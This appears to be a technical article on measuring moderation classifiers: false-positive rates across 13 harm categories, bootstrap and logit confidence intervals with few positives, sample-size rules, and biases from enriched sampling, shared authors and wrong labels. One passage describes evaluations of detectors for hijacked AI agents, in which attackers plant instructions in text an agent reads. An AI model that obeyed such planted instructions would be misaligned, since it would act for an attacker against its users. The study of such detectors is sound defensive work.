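Resetting the threshold requires no new labels. Shire and Kim used the updated model to rescore the benign prompts they had used to set the original threshold, then chose a new 1% threshold. In all nine first-phase cases, this brought the average false-positive rate back to within 2% of its target (0.98% to 1.02% for a 1% target). In the Mistral case in the first row of the table, it also lowered recall to 35.1%, below the 39.6% before the update, so the apparent gain in detection had come entirely from flagging more prompts overall, both harmful and benign.

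Developers who set their own thresholds on OpenAI's moderation scores can do the same after each model upgrade, using a file of harmless messages.

### Thirteen thresholds at once

A harmless message has to pass every category's threshold. If category i has a false-positive rate of $\alpha_i$ on safe messages, the chance that a safe message gets at least one flag lies between these limits:

$$\max_i \alpha_i \;\le\; P(\text{any flag}) \;\le\; \sum_i \alpha_i$$

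The lower limit applies when all the categories' false alarms fall on the same messages, and the upper limit when no two categories wrongly flag the same message. If the errors are independent, the chance is $1-\prod_i(1-\alpha_i)$. For 13 categories at 0.1% each, and the 993,300 safe messages in the earlier example:

| How the errors overlap | Safe messages flagged | Number |
|---|---|---|
| completely | 0.10% | 993 |
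| subcategories only within their parents, the six parents independent | 0.60% | 5,945 |
| independently | 1.29% | 12,836 |
| never | 1.30% | 12,913 |

The false positives in OpenAI's categories probably partly overlap. If the model wrongly flags a film review for graphic violence, it is likely to flag it for violence too, but unlikely to flag it for shoplifting advice. The OpenAI document with the 13 AUPRCs doesn't include a false-positive rate for the overall flag, which an operator who acts on that flag would need.

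Pairwise AUCs can't give the total number of safe messages wrongly flagged either. Suppose two systems' scores for each harm have the same distributions within every true category. One system gives its highest scores to the same safe messages in all 13 categories, while the other gives them to different safe messages in each category. Every AUC that uses a harm's score is the same for both systems, but the second wrongly flags 13 times as many safe messages. Adding a category can even raise M while adding false alarms.

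An evaluator can easily measure the total directly by applying all the thresholds to a random sample of safe messages and counting those with at least one flag. A platform that wants to guarantee a total of at most 0.1%, however the errors overlap, could limit each of the 13 categories to about 0.008%. Equal limits are rarely sensible, though, because catching a suicidal message may justify many more false alarms than catching an insult.

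### Why developers still use ranking measures

Defenders of the AUC can reply that a result at one threshold is noisy, depends on one organisation's policy and encourages tuning. Each of these objections has some merit.

Part of the noise comes from the threshold itself. *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of screening for dangerous biological designs, has 362 negatives, so about four of them determine a 1% threshold, which the paper calls unstable. Even with 1,000 negatives, as in Shire and Kim's first phase, the threshold sits near the tenth-highest score, and its true false-positive rate could easily be between 0.5% and 1.7%. A moderation team can reduce this noise because harmless messages are plentiful. With 100,000 of them, about 100 scores lie above a 0.1% threshold. More harmless messages don't reduce the other source of noise, the small number of positives used to calculate recall.

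Parodi, Verda and colleagues (2022), in *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve*, argue that using only part of the curve often discards useful data. They consider regularly shaped curves, on which the odds of flagging a positive are D times the odds of flagging a negative, with the same D at every threshold. A higher D means a higher AUC, a higher partial AUC and higher recall at every false-positive rate, so all three measures rank these classifiers in the same order. For example, raising D from 100 to 1,000 raises AUC from 0.963 to 0.994, and raises recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1% from 9% to 50%.

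On such curves, the full AUC can detect a difference with fewer data. When Parodi and colleagues compared two genes as markers for ovarian cancer, the difference in AUC was statistically significant (p = 0.027) but the difference in partial AUC was not (p = 0.141). However, they had only 53 tissue samples, and a test on so few can easily fail to detect an irregular curve. For two markers of a cancer of the lung lining, one of which had a clearly irregular curve, the partial AUC gave stronger evidence of a difference (p < 0.001, versus p = 0.043 for the full AUC). The results for Lynx-8B and Qwen2.5-32B suggest that moderation teams can't assume their curves will be regular.

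Kramár and colleagues show how closely a threshold depends on policy. They chose each threshold to minimise a weighted sum of error rates, in which the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts counted ten times as much as the miss rate. In the final test, nine of the 13 classifiers with adjustable thresholds flagged 0.1% to 0.7% of ordinary prompts, and the other four flagged 1.0% to 1.9%. Because the weights apply to rates rather than to individual mistakes, one miss can still count for more than one false alarm. If 0.03% of prompts were harmful, one miss would count as much as about 333 false alarms. A company that weighed the two errors differently, or received a different share of harmful prompts, would choose different thresholds and might prefer a different classifier.

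Developers can also tune a classifier for the false-positive rate they report. Narasimhan and Agarwal's method trains classifiers to maximise partial AUC over a chosen range of false-positive rates, and in most of their tests it achieved a higher partial AUC than training for the full AUC. This is useful if the range matches the platform's needs, but it can produce a classifier that does well at 1% and poorly at 0.1%. Measuring recall at a fixed false-positive rate usually involves a milder form of tuning, because evaluators tend to set the threshold on the test negatives. The reported rate is then exactly 1%, which a threshold chosen in advance would not achieve. Kramár and colleagues avoided this by choosing thresholds on one set of prompts and measuring errors on another.

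The AUC is therefore most useful while a model is in development, when a team may compare hundreds of versions before anyone has decided on a policy. It uses every positive and every negative, and it doesn't change when a new version only shifts all the scores, a change that a new threshold can correct. But a team that kept only the version with the highest AUC would have chosen A over B. Tracking recall at two or three low false-positive rates, such as 0.1% and 1%, would have shown B's advantage.

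## Whether bootstrap intervals are reliable with few positives

The example specified both ROC curves exactly, so B's advantage over A at strict thresholds was easy to see. A real evaluator has to estimate the curves from a test set, which may contain only a handful of positives for a rare harm. The random sample that Markov and colleagues labelled had about two examples of threatening hate. Because estimates from so few positives are uncertain, evaluators report a confidence interval, a range around the estimate. If 95% intervals were computed from many repeated test sets, 95% of them should contain the true value. The percentage that actually do is called the coverage.

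### Why Hand and Till recommend the bootstrap

For a single AUC, statisticians have formulas for the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error. M is harder because it averages many AUCs that share messages. The same few threats appear in every comparison that involves threatening hate, so if they happen to be unusually blatant, all of those AUCs rise together. A formula for M's standard error needs the correlation between every two AUCs. Four categories have 12 AUCs and 66 such correlations, and 14 categories have 182 AUCs and 16,471 correlations. Hand and Till considered the formula difficult to derive for this reason and recommended the bootstrap, which takes four steps:

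1. Draw N messages at random from the N in the test set, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Each message keeps its label and all its scores.
2. Calculate M on this resample, along with each category's own AUC.
3. Repeat a few thousand times.
4. Sort the values of M and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. What remains is the percentile interval.

In the toy case, one resample might contain the positives 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 and the negatives 0.7, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Its AUC is 8/12, compared with 10/12 for the original data. The correlations need no separate treatment because resampling whole messages keeps each message's scores together.

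A stratified bootstrap draws from each category separately, so every resample has the same number of threats as the test set. pROC's *Compute the confidence interval of the AUC* describes this as the package's bootstrap default. For M, the evaluator has to write the bootstrap loop, because pROC doesn't compute multi-class confidence intervals.

The BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated) interval uses the same resamples but different cut-off points. Instead of the percentile α, it uses

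$$\Phi\!\left(z_0+\frac{z_0+z_\alpha}{1-a(z_0+z_\alpha)}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z_\alpha$ is −1.96 or 1.96 for a 95% interval. The bias term $z_0$ comes from the share of resamples that fall below the original estimate, and a measures skewness by leaving out one message at a time. If 40% of resamples fall below the estimate and a is zero, BCa uses the 0.7th and 92.7th percentiles instead of the 2.5th and 97.5th, which moves the interval down.

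Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011) say in *pROC* that 2,000 resamples determine only the first significant digit of an interval's limits, while 10,000 give a fair estimate of the second. More resamples reduce the random error in calculating the interval, but they can't compensate for having few positives.

If the evaluator uses the test data to choose anything, such as a threshold, they have to make that choice again in each resample. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Semiparametric Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis* that intervals could cover the true value much too rarely when one estimated setting was kept fixed across resamples.

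### Comparing two classifiers on the same messages

To compare two classifiers, the evaluator scores each resample with both and records the difference in AUC. This paired bootstrap is more precise than comparing two separate intervals, because a resample with more blatant threats tends to raise both AUCs. If each AUC has a standard error of 0.048 and the two estimates have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.030, compared with 0.068 if they were treated as independent.

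Robin and colleagues compared a ROC curve from medical data with smoothed versions of the same curve. One smoothed version lowered the AUC by 5.1 percentage points (p = 0.0006). Another lowered it by only 1.5 points, but the evidence of a difference was stronger (p = 0.0000006) because its errors were more closely correlated with those of the original.

With few positives, a paired bootstrap can overstate the evidence that two classifiers differ. Suppose classifier A catches two of ten threats, and classifier B catches the same two and five more. The percentile interval for the difference in recall runs from 0.2 to 0.8, which excludes zero. The exact McNemar test uses only the five threats on which the classifiers disagree. If the classifiers were equally good, one of them would catch all five 6.25% of the time, so the difference falls just short of significance at the usual 5% level. *What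 Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a study of AI systems that check code and data, reports this exact test for its paired comparisons.

### Positives set the precision

James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a widely used formula for the standard error of an AUC in 1982. With $n_+$ positives, $n_-$ negatives and an AUC of A, it is

$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{A(1-A)+(n_+-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_--1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_+\,n_-}$$

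$Q_1$ is the chance that two random positives both outscore one random negative, and $Q_2$ is the chance that one random positive outscores two random negatives. If the scores follow exponential distributions, $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$. The rank-based version in Hand and Till's paper should not be used, because it gives a standard error of about 5 for the toy case, although an AUC cannot exceed 1.

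For an AUC of 0.95, the formula gives:

| Positives | Negatives | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.049 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.048 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 0.048 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.015 |

Ten times as many positives cut the error by two thirds, while ten thousand times as many negatives barely change it. This is because the AUC is the average, across positives, of the share of negatives that each positive outscores. More negatives make each share more accurate, but with ten positives the AUC is still an average of only ten numbers.

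DeLong's method, from 1988, uses the same idea without assuming a distribution. It divides the variance of the positives' win rates by $n_+$ and adds the corresponding term for the negatives. In the toy case, the positives' win rates are 1, 0.75 and 0.75, and the standard error is 0.19. The method is fast and is pROC's default for a full AUC. Robin and colleagues found that its tests for comparing two AUCs agree closely with bootstrap tests.

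### Resamples with no positives

Suppose a category has three positives in a large test set. An ordinary resample contains three on average, but about 5% contain none ($e^{-3}$), so the category's AUC is undefined in those resamples. If 13 categories have three positives each, about half of all resamples lack at least one category, and M is undefined in that half. pROC ignores such resamples and prints a warning. The resulting interval for M would describe only the resamples in which every category appeared.

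Stratification fixes this, but a small group still allows few different resamples. Tasche (2009), in *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves*, a paper on credit scores, tabulates the number for different group sizes. Three items allow 10, five allow 126 and ten allow 92,378. With a single positive, every stratified resample contains that same message, so the interval is calculated as if its win rate were certain.

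There is also a limit on how well percentile intervals can do with so few positives. A resample's average win rate can't be lower than the lowest win rate in the test set or higher than the highest. If all the positives in the test set happen to be easier than average, the whole interval lies above the true AUC. Let q be the share of all positives whose win rate is above the true AUC. With n positives, and enough negatives that their sampling error is negligible, coverage is at most

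$$1-q^n-(1-q)^n$$

The next table gives this limit for two cases. In the first, q, the share of positives with above-average win rates, is 50%. The second uses the exponential distributions behind Hanley and McNeil's formula, with an AUC of 0.95. In that case q is 85%, because a few very low-scoring positives pull the average win rate down.

| Positives | Highest possible coverage, q = 50% | Highest possible coverage, q = 85% |
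|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 37% |
| 5 | 94% | 55% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 79% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 96% |

With fewer than six positives, a percentile interval cannot reach 95% coverage even in the favourable case. Moderation is probably closer to the less favourable case, since a good classifier scores most threats very high and a few veiled ones very low. A test set with ten threats may easily contain no veiled ones. BCa intervals have the same limit because they use different percentiles of the same resamples.

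### Perfect scores and intervals of zero width

If every positive in the test set outscores every negative, the AUC is 1 in every resample, so the percentile interval runs from 1 to 1. The BCa interval is undefined because no resample falls below the estimate, and DeLong's standard error is zero. The code in pROC's *R/ci.auc.R* warns that such an interval "can be misleading".

Ten positives are too few to justify that certainty. Suppose a threshold fixed in advance catches all ten. A classifier with a true miss rate of 26% would do this about 5% of the time, because 0.74 to the tenth power is about 0.05. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below 26%. If the classifier missed 26% of threats and scored those missed threats like ordinary messages, its AUC would be about 0.87.

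The same thing happens when an evaluator bootstraps recall. If a classifier's true recall is 95%, it catches every positive in 60% of tests with ten positives, and each of those tests produces an interval from 100% to 100%. Coverage therefore can't exceed 40% with ten positives, 64% with 20, or 92% with 50.

### A narrow interval for M

Each category, including safe content, appears in 2/c of the pairs in M, or one seventh with OpenAI's 13 categories plus "safe". Suppose threatening hate has ten positives and each of its pairwise AUCs has a standard error of 0.048. In the worst case for M, all of those errors move together, but they still add only about 0.007 (0.048/7) to M's standard error. If the other categories have plenty of examples, M might be 0.95 ± 0.014, while the uncertainty for threatening hate is about ± 0.09.

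The interval for M is correct for M, but it gives almost no information about performance on the rarest harm. A published interval for M therefore needs each category's interval and number of positives beside it. The bootstrap provides these intervals with almost no extra computation, since each resample already contains the pairwise values.

### Coverage studies of a single AUC

Tasche measured how often intervals for an AUC capture the true value when positives are few. The positives were borrowers who defaulted, and each simulated test set also had 250 borrowers who did not. The scores came from two normal distributions with a true AUC of 0.716, or from a 17-grade rating scale with nearly the same AUC. Tasche ran 100 simulations for each number of defaulters, with 999 resamples in each, and compared a bootstrap interval with one based on a normal approximation:

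| Defaulters | Bootstrap | Normal | Bootstrap, 17 grades | Normal, 17 grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 82% | 88% | 74% | 81% |
| 10 | 86% | 87% | 88% | 91% |
| 15 | 88% | 92% | 87% | 90% |
| 25 | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| 45 | 96% | 95% | 94% | 94% |

With only 100 simulations per row, a method whose true coverage is 95% could easily show anywhere from 91% to 99%. The shortfall at five defaulters is real, but the table is too imprecise to distinguish 93% coverage from 95%.

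The intervals were also very wide. In the first five simulations with continuous scores, the bootstrap interval was on average 0.46 wide with five defaulters, 0.22 with 25 and 0.17 with 45. But in one simulation on the 17-grade scale, all five defaulters happened to have bad ratings, and the interval was narrow and far too high. It ran from 0.914 to 1, with an estimated AUC of 0.952, while the true value was 0.714.

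With five defaulters and continuous scores, the bootstrap interval for the AUC excluded 0.5 in 62 of the 100 simulations, which suggests that the score separates defaulters from non-defaulters. The exact Mann–Whitney test was significant in only 43. Tasche concludes that bootstrap intervals are too narrow with 20 defaulters or fewer, and prefers the normal approximation in that range.

Two features of Tasche's design limit how far the results apply to moderation. Tasche used the "basic" bootstrap, which mirrors the percentile interval around the estimate and usually performs worse. On the other hand, an AUC of 0.716 is an easy case because the win rates spread fairly evenly around their average. Good moderation classifiers have higher AUCs, where the win rates are skewed and make the intervals less reliable.

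*A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve* (Kottas, Kuss and Zapf, 2014) tested interval formulas at higher AUCs, with 10,000 simulations per setting. At an AUC of 0.9 with 20 positives and 20 negatives, the ordinary interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) covered the true value only 89% of the time. An interval calculated on the logit scale covered it about 95% of the time or slightly more. The logit, log(A/(1 − A)) where A is the AUC, stretches the region near 1, so the interval can extend further below the estimate than above it.

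*Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* (2022) supports the same choice. It combined DeLong's standard error with the logit scale and found coverage close to 95% with as few as 63 items in total. None of these studies used ten positives with thousands of negatives. The nearest test by Kottas and colleagues had a 9-to-1 class ratio, and the logit interval's coverage fell slightly below 95%.

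### Coverage studies of recall and F1

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, ran simulations for text classifiers. Those for recall, precision and other simple proportions used sample sizes from 10 to 250 and true values from 0.5 to 0.95. For recall, the relevant sample size is the number of positives in the test set, not the total number of messages.

The textbook (Wald) interval did worst. Its coverage was 60% or lower in some settings with a high true value and few items. The percentile bootstrap rarely reached 95% coverage at a true value of 0.95. Coverage also fell sharply at particular sample sizes, because recall on a small set can take only a few values. BCa did better but still had problems when the sample was small and the true value was high.

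The standard Wilson, Agresti–Coull and Clopper–Pearson intervals all did well throughout. Agresti–Coull is the simplest, adding two successes and two failures before applying the textbook formula. Clopper–Pearson is exact, so its coverage is never below 95%, but its intervals are slightly wider.

None of these formulas applies to F1, because it is not a simple proportion. Anglin's solution is a pseudo-count bootstrap, which adds one true positive, one false positive, one false negative and one true negative to the test set before resampling. In the simulations, 10% of the items were positive. With 30 to 100 items, or about 3 to 10 positives, the ordinary percentile interval rarely reached 90% coverage, while the pseudo-count interval almost always reached at least 95%.

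### Coverage studies with several classes

There appears to be no published coverage study of M. The closest is *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026), which tested the one-versus-rest average AUC among other measures. It used 19 models for each of 12 image-classification tasks with two to six classes, fitted a smooth distribution to each model's scores, and treated that distribution as the truth. It then drew thousands of simulated test sets from each distribution.

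The percentile bootstrap was the most robust across measures, and the basic bootstrap was usually the worst. BCa had better coverage than the percentile method for AUC in small samples. For a typical model, percentile intervals for AUC reached 92.5% coverage with about 25 images, but they were still more than 0.05 wide with 1,000 images.

Intervals for averages that give each class equal weight needed more data to be reliable than intervals for averages over all items. Coverage reached about 94% with 50 images for plain accuracy, but took 150 for balanced accuracy, which averages the classes' recalls. With 50 images, imbalanced data accounted for 18 of the 23 most severe failures for balanced accuracy. M also weights classes equally, so it probably has the same weakness.

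*Statistical Inference of the Matthews Correlation Coefficient for Multiclass Classification* (2025) found a similar pattern for that coefficient. In small, imbalanced samples, interval coverage fell furthest below 95% for the version that gives every class equal weight.

There is less evidence about differences between classifiers. *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* measured the gain in AUC from adding a variable to a medical model. Percentile intervals had coverage between 94% and 96% in 56% of the scenarios, and a bias-corrected version did in 50%. When the added variable was useless, the intervals covered the true difference of zero too often.

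### Remedies and when they work

Stratification prevents empty categories and suits M, whose true value doesn't depend on how common each category is. It is less suitable for precision or AUPRC on a random sample of traffic, because the number of positives is uncertain and stratification leaves that uncertainty out of the interval.

**The logit scale** is the best-supported choice for a single AUC with about 20 positives or more. The lower and upper limits are

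$$\text{logit}^{-1}\!\left(\text{logit}(A)\pm 1.96\,\frac{\text{SE}}{A(1-A)}\right)$$

For an AUC of 0.95 with ten positives, the ordinary interval runs from 0.86 to 1.04, although AUC can't exceed 1, and the logit interval runs from 0.72 to 0.99. With 100 positives, the logit interval narrows to 0.91 to 0.97. The logit method estimates the spread of win rates from the positives in the test set, so it can't account for veiled threats if the set contains none. It also fails completely when the AUC is 1.

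Kottas and colleagues also propose a simpler formula that uses only the AUC and the total number of items. It works for groups of equal size, but its median coverage fell to 76% at a ratio of one to nine. For ten positives among 10,010 messages, it would give a standard error of 0.0025 instead of 0.048.

Exact intervals are suitable for recall at a fixed threshold, even when the classifier catches every positive. The evaluator has to choose the threshold before looking at the test positives, and setting it on the test negatives adds error. *An overview of methods for receiver operating characteristic analysis* (2024) describes the Wilson interval as inadequate for recall read off an estimated ROC curve and compares it with the bootstrap. With 100,000 harmless messages, the error in the threshold is small, so the exact interval is a good approximation.

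Pseudo-counts are useful for F1, and for precision when a classifier has flagged only a few items. If a classifier catches ten positives out of ten, the percentile interval for recall has no width. Adding one hit and one miss widens it to 75% to 100%. With only two or three real positives, though, the invented items have almost as much influence as the real ones. Anglin tested the method on proportions and F1, not on AUC or M.

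A team can also check its chosen interval method by simulation. The team assumes plausible score distributions, draws thousands of artificial test sets with the planned number of positives, and counts how many intervals contain the known true value. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* did this for its own intervals and found that they contained the true value about 80% of the time, instead of 95%, when the true rate was 0.03. The simulation required no further runs of the AI models.

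### Thirteen intervals at once

If 13 independent intervals each have 95% coverage, there is a 49% chance that at least one misses its true value. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% error allowance by 13, so that each interval has 99.6% coverage. This makes the intervals about 47% wider, and a team needs 2.2 times as many positives to restore the original width.

The correction makes the bootstrap limits less reliable, because each one now depends on the most extreme 0.19% of resamples, or about four out of 2,000. The team needs far more resamples, and with few positives the extremes are the least trustworthy part of the distribution. A formula on the logit scale, or an exact interval for recall, is a better basis for the correction.

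Whether a team should correct for multiple comparisons depends on its claim. A team that searches 13 categories for one where a new classifier is better should correct, because each category is another chance of a lucky result. A team that claims every category meets a minimum recall doesn't need to. If that claim is false, at least one category falls short, and the team would accept the claim only if that category's interval were wrong.

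### How many positives a category needs

When negatives are plentiful, Hanley and McNeil's formula reduces to a simple rule for the number of positives. For a 95% interval of ± h around an AUC of A,

$$n_+ \approx \frac{1.96^2}{h^2}\cdot\frac{A^2(1-A)}{1+A}$$

The table combines this rule with Anglin's figures for recall, which give a range because they cover two methods, the pseudo-count bootstrap and Agresti–Coull.

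| Measure and true value | Positives for ± 0.05 | Positives for ± 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall 0.80 | 243–245 | 978–983 |
| Recall 0.90 | 138–145 | 547–562 |
| Recall 0.95 | 78–93 | 297–314 |
| AUC 0.90 | 66 | 263 |
| AUC 0.95 | 36 | 143 |

Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many positives. AUC needs fewer positives than recall because the share of negatives a positive outscores carries more information than whether the classifier caught it. If each positive outscores either all the negatives or none of them, the AUC figures roughly double and that advantage can disappear. The entry of 36 is also too low because the true interval is not symmetric with so few positives.

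At the prevalences in the million-message example, a random sample of traffic with 138 positives requires about 25,000 messages for harassment, 153,000 for self-harm and 460,000 for threatening hate. An enriched test set needs far less labelling.

A planned interval width is an average, so some test sets will produce a wider interval. *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* therefore bases sample size on the interval's lower limit. If the true AUC is 0.90 and a team wants an 80% chance that the lower limit exceeds 0.85, it needs 206 positives and 206 negatives.

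Comparing two classifiers can require even more positives. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.02 between two AUCs near 0.95, a team needs about 180 positives if the classifiers' errors have a correlation of 0.8, and about 900 if the errors are uncorrelated. With ten positives and a correlation of 0.8, the difference would have to be about 0.085 for the same chance of detection. That is impossible if the weaker classifier has an AUC of 0.95, because AUC cannot exceed 1.

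## What resampling one test set cannot show

Threatening hate is so rare that a team will probably use a classifier to find test examples instead of labelling random messages. A bootstrap interval won't show how this affects the result. The bootstrap redraws messages from the same test set, so every resample inherits the team's selection method and any labelling mistakes, and is scored by the same model. An interval can have exactly 95% coverage for test sets built the same way and still exclude the AUC that the model being tested would have on real traffic.

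### Test items chosen by score

Markov and colleagues used such a search to collect training data. They combined random messages with messages that scored above a threshold and others that scored close to 0.5. For the same amount of labelling, the search raised the share of harmful messages from 3.4% to about 40% and made threatening hate 22 times as common.

The larger number of positives does no harm in itself, because AUC doesn't depend on class sizes. The bias comes from which positives and negatives the search finds. Suppose a team uses classifier A, which flags 90% of self-harm messages and 1% of the rest, to collect test data for a new classifier. Here are invented AUCs for the new classifier on each combination of messages:

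| | Against negatives A flags | Against negatives A doesn't flag |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm messages A flags | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Self-harm messages A misses | 0.30 | 0.80 |

The overall AUC is the average of these four values, weighted by how often each combination occurs. It therefore depends on how many of the test messages A flagged:

| Test set | Positives A flags | Negatives A flags | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
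| Real traffic | 90% | 1% | 0.968 |
| 900 positives and 900 negatives, each drawn at random | 90% | 1% | 0.968 |
| 5,000 flagged and 5,000 unflagged messages | 99.9% | 48% | 0.850 |

Two biases partly cancel in the last row. The extra suspicious negatives alone would lower the AUC to 0.822, while the shortage of hard positives alone would raise it to 0.987. Selection by score can therefore make a classifier look better or worse than it is. If the team tested A on these data, A's recall would appear to be 99.9%, because the search rarely finds the positives A misses.

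*Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (2026) similarly concluded that, when labels are scarce, a sound classifier's reported result may depend more on how the evaluators chose the items than on how well the classifier works.

### Weighting by the chance of selection

The standard correction gives each message a weight $w$ equal to 1 divided by its chance of entering the test set. Tan and Heagerty (2019), in *Surrogate-guided sampling designs for classification of rare outcomes*, apply this to medical records. With i running over the positives, j over the negatives and s for the scores, the weighted AUC is

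$$\text{AUC}_w=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j w_i w_j\,\mathbf 1[s_i>s_j]}{\sum_i\sum_j w_i w_j}$$

In the example, the team labels 5,000 of the 10,801 messages that A flags and 5,000 of the 989,199 that it doesn't. Weighting the labeled messages in these two groups by about 2.2 and 198, respectively, restores the proportions of real traffic on average.

The drawback is a much larger sampling error. A test set like this one contains about 375 self-harm messages that A flagged but, on average, only 0.45 that A missed, and about 63% of such test sets contain no missed ones. In those test sets, the weighted AUC is around 0.987, with a bootstrap interval from roughly 0.979 to 0.995. The interval excludes the true value of 0.968 because no resample can contain a kind of message that the test set lacks.

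Any self-harm message in the test set that A missed counts as much as 92 flagged ones. The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, estimates how many equally weighted items would give the same precision. For the 376 positives, it is about 25.

Tan and Heagerty simulated an outcome that affected 5% of patients, using a marker that picked out 40% of the positives and 5% of the negatives. With equal numbers of marked and unmarked records, the weighted AUC was unbiased once the test set had more than about 150 records. But its variance was about the same as for a random sample of equal size, so adding more marked records did not make the estimate more precise. With three marked records for every unmarked one, the variance was noticeably higher. They did not test rarer outcomes, and most harm categories are far rarer than 5%.

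Moderate enrichment can still help. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system Pinterest uses to estimate how often users see prohibited content. Each item's chance of selection depends on its views and on a risk score raised to a chosen power. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, raising the power from 0 (ignoring the score) to 1 increased the share of positives in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the interval by about 46%. A power of 4 increased the share to 20%, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with a power of 1, because a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate. These results are for prevalence, but extreme weights cause the same problem for AUC.

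Pinterest's formula includes a small constant so that every item has some chance of selection. Without such a constant, weighting can't correct for the kinds of message that the search never picks. The team also needs to record each message's chance of selection when it draws the sample. If it didn't, it can try to estimate them afterwards. Medical researchers face the same problem when only some patients receive the definitive test. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) describes how to use logistic regression to estimate each patient's chance of receiving the test, but a poor model gives wrong weights.

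### Which negatives the test contains

Many benchmarks are not samples of real traffic, so their examples have no selection probabilities to use as weights. The people who build these benchmarks choose which negatives to include, and that choice can change precision as much as prevalence does.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured this effect on a different task, detecting hijacked AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as email, and an attacker can hijack one by planting instructions in text it reads. In the eleven earlier evaluations Abbasi and colleagues examined, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, although successful attacks are probably rare in practice.

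One of their detectors had an AUC of 0.879 and caught 77% of attacks at a threshold chosen on training data. At a prevalence of 2%, its precision was only 0.076, or about 12 false alarms for every real attack. The test set had 600 ordinary harmless sessions and 225 "hard" ones that are easier to mistake for attacks. Precision depended heavily on the mix:

| Negatives | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% prevalence | 95% interval |
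|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary only | 11.8% | 0.117 | 0.097–0.145 |
| the test set's mix (27% hard) | 19.2% | 0.076 | 0.067–0.088 |
| hard only | 38.7% | 0.039 | 0.034–0.047 |

The intervals don't overlap. Each allows for sampling error within one mix but not for the choice of mix.

An evaluator can measure the false-positive rate for each kind of negative, then average the rates, weighting each by that kind's share of real harmless traffic. If 1% of harmless sessions were hard, this detector's overall false-positive rate would be 12.1% and its precision about 0.115. Moderation teams can estimate these shares from a random sample of harmless messages.

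The way an evaluator adjusts prevalence also affects the width of the interval. An earlier version of the study discarded attacks until they made up 2% of the test set, which left about 17 of the 831 attacks alongside 825 negatives. The final version kept all 831 and put the 2% into the precision formula instead. For this detector, discarding attacks made the interval 2.46 times as wide, and narrowing it to the same width would take about six times as much data.

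### Messages that share an author or a template

The ordinary bootstrap treats messages as independent, but for rare harms they often aren't, because one person may send dozens of threats. A classifier that misses one of an author's threats is more likely to miss the others, so 30 threats from one person carry less information than 30 from different people.

The design effect measures how much this increases the variance. With B messages per author, it is approximately

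$$1+\rho(B-1)$$

where ρ, the intra-class correlation, is the share of the variance that comes from differences between authors. Suppose 140 threats come from 14 authors, with ten each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1.9, so the 140 threats are worth about 74 independent ones and the interval should be 38% wider.

Anglin compared two bootstraps that take authors into account. A cluster bootstrap draws authors with replacement and keeps all of their texts. A hierarchical bootstrap also draws authors, but then redraws texts within each one. In the simulations, the classifier was right 90% of the time on average, ρ was about 0.1, and each test set had between 5 and 50 people. Anglin tested both methods with and without pseudo-counts, here an imaginary extra author with one success and one failure. With pseudo-counts, coverage was:

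| Method | About 3 texts per person | About 30 texts per person, 20 people |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster bootstrap | close to 95% | 91.7% |
| Hierarchical bootstrap | above 95% | 94.7% |

Anglin recommends the cluster bootstrap when each person contributes only a few texts, because the hierarchical intervals are then wider than necessary. With about 30 texts per person, the hierarchical bootstrap is better. An Agresti–Coull interval did equally well, with 94.7% coverage, when adjusted for the effective sample size and the small number of people. Without those adjustments, its coverage was about 65%.

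Adding texts by new authors narrows the confidence interval more than adding texts by the same authors. With 400 texts in total and ρ = 0.1, Anglin's interval for a recall of 0.90 is ± 0.043 with ten texts per author and ± 0.093 with 50.

These results are for simple proportions such as recall. Bootstrapping M by author adds a further difficulty, because the number of positives in each category can vary between resamples. If all the threats in a large test set came from two authors, about 14% of resamples would contain no threats, leaving M undefined.

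Shared templates can be worse than shared authors. In one synthetic benchmark that Abbasi and colleagues used, each type of session had its own template, and a simple classifier based on word frequencies had an AUC of 0.999 (interval 0.999 to 1.000). When they tested the same classifier on a second benchmark, its AUC was 0.520, close to chance. Resampling the first benchmark could not have revealed this drop, because every resample contained the same templates.

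### Wrong labels

Suppose a classifier's true AUC is 0.95, and ten messages in the test set are labelled "threatening hate" but two of them are ordinary messages. Those two outscore a random negative only half the time, so the measured AUC is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86. The opposite mistake hardly matters, because two real threats among 100,000 negatives would lower the AUC by about 0.00001.

More generally, let a be the share of labelled positives that are real and b the share of labelled negatives that are real. If labelling mistakes are unrelated to the scores, the equations that Chang and colleagues use for imperfect labels imply

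$$\text{measured AUC}=\tfrac12+(a+b-1)\left(\text{AUC}-\tfrac12\right)$$

*Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) uses an equivalent relation to train classifiers on unreliable labels.

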